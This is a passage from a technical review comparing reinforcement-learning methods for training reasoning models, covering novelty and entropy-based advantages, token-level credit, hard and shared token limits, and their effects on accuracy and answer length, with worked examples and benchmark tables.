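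νᵢ = √(1 − Σⱼ wᵢⱼSᵢⱼ²)

Here S is the cosine similarity between two rollouts' vectors. The weights w add up to 1 across the other rollouts, and each right answer weighs 7.4 times as much as a wrong one. The program then rescales novelty within the group, for example so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1, and computes the reward

r × (1 + λ × rescaled novelty)

where r is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It limits the result to between −3 and 3.

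Suppose there are five rollouts. Two are right and use the usual method, one is right and uses an unusual method, one is nearly right and uses the usual method, and one is wrong in an unusual way. The three rollouts that use the usual method have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, and λ is 1.

| Rollout | Novelty | Rescaled | Reward | Advantage | Ordinary GRPO |
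|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, usual method (two) | 0.77 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.62 | +0.82 |
| Right, unusual method | 0.99 | 1 | 2.00 | +1.11 | +0.82 |
| Wrong, near miss | 0.69 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.85 | −1.22 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.99 | 1 | −2.00 | −1.51 | −1.22 |

The near miss is penalised less than under GRPO, and the unusual failure is penalised more. Liang and colleagues say that a near miss can earn more than −1, but under the printed formula it never can. The near miss is penalised less here only because the other rewards have changed.

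The rule assumes that a wrong answer is probably nonsense if it differs from the right ones. This is plausible when the group contains several right answers. But when only one of 16 answers is right, it makes up only about 35 per cent of the weight in each wrong answer's novelty score, so the score mostly measures how much a wrong answer differs from the other wrong answers.

G²RL's rule penalises exploration when every rollout fails. Suppose three of four wrong answers repeat the same mistake and the fourth tries something new. The new attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, and the three repeated failures get +0.58 each. As with a length penalty, any λ above zero gives the same numbers. Ordinary GRPO would leave the model unchanged. On hard problems, G²RL can therefore discourage the kind of attempt that might eventually lead to a solution, unless the training program discards groups with no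 right answer.

The rescaling may also magnify trivial differences. The average similarity between answers to the same AIME problem was about 0.21 in a model trained with ordinary GRPO. At that similarity, every rollout has a novelty of about 0.98, and rescaling stretches the small differences between rollouts to the full range from 0 to 1.

The method still did well on Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier reasoning training. EVOL-RL, in the third row, measures novelty with a separate model that compares the meaning of answers.

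| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, at least one right in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 79.0 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 41.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 80.0 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 39.8 |
| G²RL | 80.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 45.0 |

On AIME 2025, a plain entropy bonus accounted for six of the ten points that G²RL gained over GRPO. A general bonus can evidently help, even though some of the uncertainty it adds is noise.

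### Sharing credit among tokens

AsymGRPO and G²RL give every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the advantage among tokens according to entropy, using opposite rules for right and wrong answers.

They first tested how often success and failure repeat. For each of two base models, they chose 20 moderately difficult problems, with two right and two wrong answers to each. In every answer they found one passage where the model was uncertain and one where it was confident, then had the model generate 64 continuations from the start of each passage. The table shows how often the continuations were right.

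| Model | Original answer | From confident passage (%) | From uncertain passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | right | 57.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | wrong | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | right | 62.5 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | wrong | 3.2 | 15.9 |

Successes that passed through an uncertain point were harder to repeat, and failures were harder to escape from a confident point. In a further test on new failures, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" at confident points. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.9 to 25.8 per cent, so some of these attempts were still recoverable.

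Their method, EAPO, gives more credit to uncertain tokens in right answers and more blame to confident tokens in wrong ones. It scales each token's entropy to a number h between 0 and 1. The token's weight is proportional to 4^h in an answer with a positive advantage and 4^(−h) in one with a negative advantage, and the weights in each answer average 1. If a fifth of the tokens have h = 1 and the rest have h = 0, answers with advantages of +1 and −1 divide them as follows:

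| Token | In the right answer | In the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | +2.50 | −0.29 |
| Confident | +0.63 | −1.18 |

A word such as "alternatively" becomes more likely on balance when it appears at an uncertain point in both answers. Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, by contrast, penalises uncertain tokens that come late in long correct answers.

Yeo and colleagues tested all nine combinations of rules on Qwen3-4B-Base. The figures are mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

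| Right answers: most credit to | Wrong answers: most blame on confident tokens | Blame shared equally | Most blame on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| All tokens equally | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Confident tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

Each half of the method added about two points by itself, and together they added 6.5. This is good evidence that right and wrong answers need different rules. The gain on AIME 2024 also held up over three training runs, with a mean of 20.2 per cent for EAPO and 12.8 for GRPO. The advantage was much smaller for models that could already reason, at 2.0 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.0 on Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO.

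Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, is similar but uses the probability of the token the model wrote. It gives extra weight to improbable tokens in right answers and probable ones in wrong answers, then gradually removes that extra weight. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it raised mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 60.1 per cent with DAPO to 63.4 per cent. Yeo and colleagues could not reproduce this success in their set-up, where A3PO's training reward collapsed. A version of EAPO that used token probability in place of entropy collapsed too. The team suggests that an unlikely token can appear by chance even when the model is confident, so probability is a noisier sign than entropy that the model faced a real choice.

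### Problems the model almost never solves

These methods can only reinforce a success that has already occurred. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when successes are very rare. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, then trained the model on them using groups of eight attempts per problem.

Adding an entropy bonus barely changed how many problems the model could solve, compared with ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early in the run and never came back down. Raising the clipping limit also increased entropy and did no better.

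The bonus failed because of how GRPO calculates advantages. The starting model was right in 0.57 per cent of attempts, so at first fewer than one group in 20 contained a success. In the other groups, every advantage was zero, and the bonus kept making the model more random without any reward to distinguish the useful variations.

Qu and colleagues explain the clipping result differently. A rare success contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A higher clipping limit allows a large increase in the probability of some of them, often words such as "wait" or "maybe", but a single update can't teach the model the whole solution. The update mainly makes the model's usual choices less probable, and repeated updates make this worse. The higher limit was still the strongest baseline in Gu and colleagues' tests, where the model solved most training-style problems at least sometimes.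 Its value therefore seems to depend on how often the model succeeds.

To supply the missing successes, the researchers add the opening of a human-written solution to half of the training prompts and ask the model to continue from it. The other half contain the same problems without this help. The table gives accuracy on the hard training problems, in per cent.

| Training problems | Without openings | With openings |
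|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 | 15.5 |
| Hard and 256 easier ones | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2 | 14.0 |

Ordinary training made progress when it used only the hard problems, but lost most of that progress when easier problems dominated the mixture. The openings prevented this loss but helped less on new problems. With 1,000 easier problems in the mixture, they raised accuracy from 61.9 to 62.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and from 37.0 to 40.5 per cent on a harder contest. Unlike the other methods, this one also needs a written solution to each hard problem.

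### Effects on answer length

None of these methods has been shown to save tokens. G²RL lengthened answers faster than GRPO, the entropy bonus or EVOL-RL did. A3PO's answers were longer than DAPO's, and EAPO's were longer than GRPO's. Gu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for AsymGRPO.

EAPO's longer responses do not seem to explain its higher accuracy. Yeo and colleagues made the competing models continue by removing the end of each answer and adding "Wait". The best of these models reached 15.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with about 6,200 tokens, while EAPO reached 20.2 per cent with 5,300. The comparison is limited, though, because forcing a model to continue is a poor substitute for training it to use more tokens well.

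Tang and colleagues found that giving right answers more weight in the policy update can shorten responses. In the extreme case, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its right answers, and it eventually stopped reasoning. When they asked it for the area of a triangle with altitudes of 12, 15 and 20, it wrote only the number 150. Training only on wrong answers produced longer responses and eventually garbled text.

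If this pattern holds for individual problems, AsymGRPO may even increase wasted reasoning. On a problem that the model solves seven times in eight, AsymGRPO's final setting gives right answers less weight relative to wrong ones than GRPO does, which should favour longer answers on easy problems.

These methods are more promising when combined with a length penalty. In the group of four correct answers that illustrated the DECS theorem, such a penalty gave high-entropy tokens a total push of about −1,790. EAPO's weights would change this to about +1,450 without changing each answer's average advantage. The penalty would still favour shorter answers, but it would fall mainly on confident tokens. Yeo and colleagues did not test this combination, and the only length penalty in their runs started when an answer neared the token limit.

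## Hard token limits instead of a length penalty

Most of the rewards so far depend on an answer's exact length. A hard limit is simpler, because a right answer that finishes within it earns 1 and everything else earns 0. *DLER*, by researchers at NVIDIA, argues that earlier methods lost accuracy because of faults in the optimisation, not because their penalties were too crude. If so, elaborate asymmetric rewards may be unnecessary.

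With a limit of 4,000 tokens, only A earns a reward in the four-rollout example. Its advantage is +1.73, while B, C and D get −0.58 each. B would have found the right answer at 6,000 tokens, but the program stops it at 4,000 and scores it the same as C and D, the two failures.

Unlike a graded penalty, a limit stops putting pressure on answers to get shorter once they fit. If every answer in a group is wrong, or every answer is right and within the limit, the rewards are equal and the group has no effect. The pressure remains at full strength when some right answers exceed the limit. With the same limit, four right answers of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens get +1, +1, −1 and −1.

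The limit must also be tight to save tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers were nearly twice as long under a limit of 32,000 tokens as under one of 16,000, but earned little extra reward. The model wrote more on every kind of problem, not just the hard ones.

### DLER's three repairs

The NVIDIA team trained two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a 4,000-token limit and 16 rollouts per problem. They blame three faults for the usual loss of accuracy.

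The first is noise in the advantages. Many rollouts score zero only because they did not finish in time, and GRPO can amplify this noise by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 rollouts, a lone success gets 3.9 times the advantage that each success gets when eight succeed. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which lowers the ratio to 1.9. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy kept falling with GRPO. With the batch-wise version, it began to recover after about 100 steps and was about three points higher than with GRPO at a similar length. The paper's proof that noisier rewards bias GRPO more is less convincing, because it compares a standardised advantage with an unstandardised one and so counts a change of scale as bias.

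The second fault is a loss of entropy. The usual clipping limit excluded about 1 per cent of tokens from the update, many of them high-entropy words such as "wait". DLER raises the upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent, as does one of Gu and colleagues' baselines. With the higher limit, entropy fell at first and then rose again.

The third is a shortage of useful groups. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40 per cent. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples more problems until the batch is full. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The step probably helps because it gives each update more usable comparisons. DLER concludes instead that easy problems had pulled the model towards very short answers, but groups with equal rewards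 have zero advantages, so they can't do this directly.

The results were strong. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with mean tokens in brackets.

| Model and training | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B**, before training | 84.3 (5,500) | 29.8 (16,916) | 44.1 (11,620) |
| DLER | 87.0 (1,652) | 34.4 (3,551) | 48.3 (2,563) |
| **7B**, before training | 93.6 (3,999) | 55.4 (13,241) | 58.2 (8,837) |
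| DLER | 94.2 (1,634) | 55.6 (3,230) | 60.5 (2,592) |

The 7-billion-parameter model used a quarter as many tokens on AIME as before, with no loss of accuracy. The limit also shortened failed attempts more than successful ones, without a special rule for them. On AIME, wrong answers went from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and right answers from 245 to 108.

A variant lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems the model solves more than half the time. This shortened the larger model's answers by another 10 per cent, but its AIME score fell by 1.7 points.

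Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, simplify the method further. They train the model to imitate only its own correct answers that fit within the limit. Across five benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 59.0 per cent accuracy with 10,178 tokens to 59.9 per cent with 2,186. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 73.3 per cent with 8,199 tokens to 72.8 per cent with 2,454.

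### Fewer problems solved over many attempts

Average accuracy does not show how the set of problems DLER's model can solve has changed. The next table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once, with the average time per problem in brackets.

| Attempts per problem | Original model (%) | DLER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 (93 s) | 55.6 (24 s) |
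| 4 | 77.8 (144 s) | 66.7 (27 s) |
| 16 | 83.3 (221 s) | 75.2 (34 s) |
| 256 | not reported | 83.3 (85 s) |

*DLER* presents these figures as an advantage because its model reached 83.3 per cent in less than half the time. That saving is useful if there is a way to pick the right answer out of 256 attempts. But the two models are equally accurate on a single attempt, and DLER's solves fewer problems when given 16 attempts. It must have become more reliable on some problems and less likely to solve others, a loss that asymmetric rewards are meant to prevent.

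Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* when they trained six Qwen3 models with hard token limits. On AIME 2025, average accuracy held steady or rose in all six. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell in three, including the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model, where it dropped from 83.3 to 76.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues saw no such fall on average, possibly because their method never penalises long correct answers, though the studies also differ in other ways.

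### Several problems in one budget

A limit can also cover several problems at once. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three problems in one prompt, with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens. The reward is the share of the three answered correctly, plus a term for using the required format. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, but the answers before it still count.

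A token then has no fixed price. Its cost depends on whether it pushes out another answer, as Yang, Ma and colleagues explain in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026). Suppose the model has 8,000 tokens and would use 3,000, 2,500 and 2,000 on three problems, with chances of success of 60, 80 and 70 per cent. Another 1,000 tokens would raise the first chance to 80 per cent. But the total would then be 8,500, so the third problem would go unanswered. The expected reward, leaving out the format term, changes by

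(0.2 − 0.7)/3 = −0.167

If the third problem needed only 1,000 tokens, all three answers would still fit and the change would be +0.067. The table compares this with using no limit and a fixed penalty of 0.3 per 8,000 tokens, or 0.0375 per 1,000.

| Effect of 1,000 extra tokens | Shared budget | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| First chance rises 20 points, all answers fit | +0.067 | +0.029 |
| First chance rises 5 points, all answers fit | +0.017 | −0.021 |
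| First chance rises 20 points, total passes 8,000 | −0.167 | +0.029 |

The shared budget allows even slightly useful reasoning while there is room, and charges heavily for it when there is not.

Sharing a token limit across several problems also helps when every rollout runs out of tokens. If each rollout had only one problem, all would score zero, but with three, a rollout that finished two correct answers still scores higher than one that finished none.

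In an April 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues tested three budget sizes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already improved by reinforcement learning. The model received one problem at a time during testing.

| Budget for three problems | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0 (8,482) | 85.0 (5,713) | 91.4 (3,099) | 43.4 (5,413) | 62.1 (7,017) |
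| 4,096 | 26.7 (2,561) | 82.5 (2,135) | 86.6 (1,524) | 46.0 (2,085) | 61.1 (2,711) |
| 5,120 | 33.3 (3,173) | 87.5 (2,637) | 87.6 (1,868) | 48.5 (2,494) | 62.9 (2,969) |
| 6,144 | 30.0 (3,527) | 80.0 (2,701) | 88.8 (1,874) | 44.9 (2,875) | 63.4 (3,116) |

At the chosen budget, the model solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems and 19 fewer of the 500 in MATH-500, so the result isn't the "free lunch" the researchers call it. The table also doesn't support their conclusion that harder benchmarks tolerate looser budgets better. They base it on a half-point gain on OlympiadBench when the budget rose from 5,120 to 6,144 tokens, but the easier MATH-500 gained more, and the model solved one fewer problem on the harder AIME.

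A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens for three problems improved from 70.0 to 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025 while using 16 per cent fewer tokens. The gain amounts to four more problems solved, and ordinary training might have produced some of it.

Yang and colleagues argue that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties, because two runs with an explicit length penalty collapsed. Both penalties were uniform, however, so the experiment did not test asymmetric ones.

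The sequel reports that training on three problems sharing 8,000 tokens used about 80 per cent fewer tokens per step than training on one problem with a 32,000-token limit. It includes no run with one problem and a short limit, so the saving could come entirely from the shorter limit. A new 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 69.7 per cent, while it used 24 per cent fewer tokens. It solved two more problems on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AIME 2025.

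A shared budget can also train a model to skip hard problems. Suppose the model has 8,000 tokens for three problems. One needs 6,000 tokens for a 30 per cent chance of success, and the other two need 1,500 each for a 90 per cent chance. Working on the hard problem leaves enough tokens for only one of the easy ones, for an expected reward of (0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4. Skipping it earns (0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. The benchmark results do not show this bias clearly, since the smaller model lost accuracy on both AIME and MATH-500 and the 4-billion-parameter model gained on both.

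### A limit that moves

A fixed limit stops shortening answers once they fit. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, use a limit that keeps moving. For each group they set a budget b equal to the median length of the right answers. A right answer of n tokens, with n below b, earns

r = min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8)

Every other answer earns 0. This is close to a hard limit, although the researchers describe it as a smooth decay. If the median is 4,000 tokens, the reward stays full up to about 3,490 tokens, falls to 0.8 just before 4,000, and is 0 after that.

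At least half of the right answers therefore get no reward, however short they are. If all ten rollouts are right and differ by only a few tokens, the shorter five still get an advantage of about +1 and the longer five about −1. The pressure to shorten answers continues throughout training, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply after about step 20. The researchers stopped training around then, after checking successive versions on two of the test benchmarks, so the results are slightly optimistic.

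The rule is harshest on hard problems. A lone right answer is its own median, so it earns zero and the model learns nothing from it. With ten rollouts and a 10 per cent solve rate, 59 per cent of the groups with any right answers have exactly one.

Even so, HMPO worked on models much larger than most in this field. The means cover mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

| Model | Mean, before | Mean, HMPO | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, HMPO |
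|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8 (23,065) | 82.8 (12,447) | 85.2 (24,947) | 84.6 (17,087) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.2 (16,863) | 85.5 (9,698) | 89.6 (18,900) | 86.5 (12,454) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.2 (13,880) | 88.1 (11,187) | 89.6 (17,666) | 90.2 (13,675) |

These models already solved most of the test problems, so the weakness with lone successes may not have shown up. In an ablation on the smallest model, a fixed limit of 12,000 tokens reduced token use by only 12 per cent. Another version let right answers above the median keep a reward of 1, which should have protected long searches, but its mean accuracy was two points lower than HMPO's. Changing the constant 0.8 to 0.4 or 1 also lowered accuracy by two to three points, so such gaps may be partly chance.

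### Right answers that run over

Wu and colleagues tested directly what happens when training stops punishing long right answers. They let the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model write up to 16,000 tokens but rewarded only right answers within 4,000. They then left different kinds of rollout out of the update:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out long right answers | Higher accuracy, longer answers |
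| Leave out all wrong answers | Reasoning collapsed after about 400 steps |
| Leave out all long answers | Long, mostly wrong answers after about 200 steps |
| Keep everything, but stop rollouts at 4,000 tokens | Best balance of accuracy and length |

The first row confirms that penalising long correct answers lowers accuracy, though sparing them uses more tokens. The second row shows that training also needs the wrong answers. Without them, training only contrasts short correct answers with long correct ones, so the model learns that shorter is always better.

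Training with a hard token limit can also collapse. When Wu and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved at most half the time, answers became very short and accuracy fell. Training on the easier problems was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on all the problems.

A softer limit helps with near misses. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that falls linearly from 1 to 0 past the budget. If the fall takes 1,000 tokens, an answer 200 tokens over budget keeps 80 per cent of its reward, but B, at 2,000 tokens over, still gets nothing.

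### What a fair comparison would need

*DLER* tried three other length rewards in its own training recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model. One of them, Laser, rewards every right answer and adds a bonus for those within the target length. None of the three was more accurate than the hard limit at the same length; they only traded accuracy against tokens differently. Laser also did better with DLER's repairs than in its original form. These results are good evidence that the optimiser matters, but none of the alternatives scaled its penalty by solve rate or applied it to only part of an answer.

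Wu and colleagues compared four methods under the same protocol: a hard token limit, Laser, a Laser variant that rewards long wrong answers, and Kimi k1.5's one-sided penalty. They judged the four comparable overall, but the ranking depended on the test. Kimi's penalty did best when answers had to fit in 2,000 tokens, but stagnated or collapsed when the model had 32,000. The study tested each penalty at only one strength, so it can't separate the effect of a penalty's form from the effect of its strength.

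Nohara and colleagues varied the strength of several asymmetric methods in a matched set-up, but did not include a hard limit. They also found that the most common answer to each problem kept getting more accurate as responses lengthened, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. Comparing only single answers would therefore undervalue longer reasoning.

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a fair comparison of hard limits and asymmetric rewards. Both methods would need the same starting model, problems, optimiser repairs and training compute. The comparison would vary both the limit and the penalty weight, repeat the training runs, and compare accuracy at equal length. Testing would need far more than 30 hard problems, a generous token limit, and several attempts per problem to reveal any problems the model can no longer solve.
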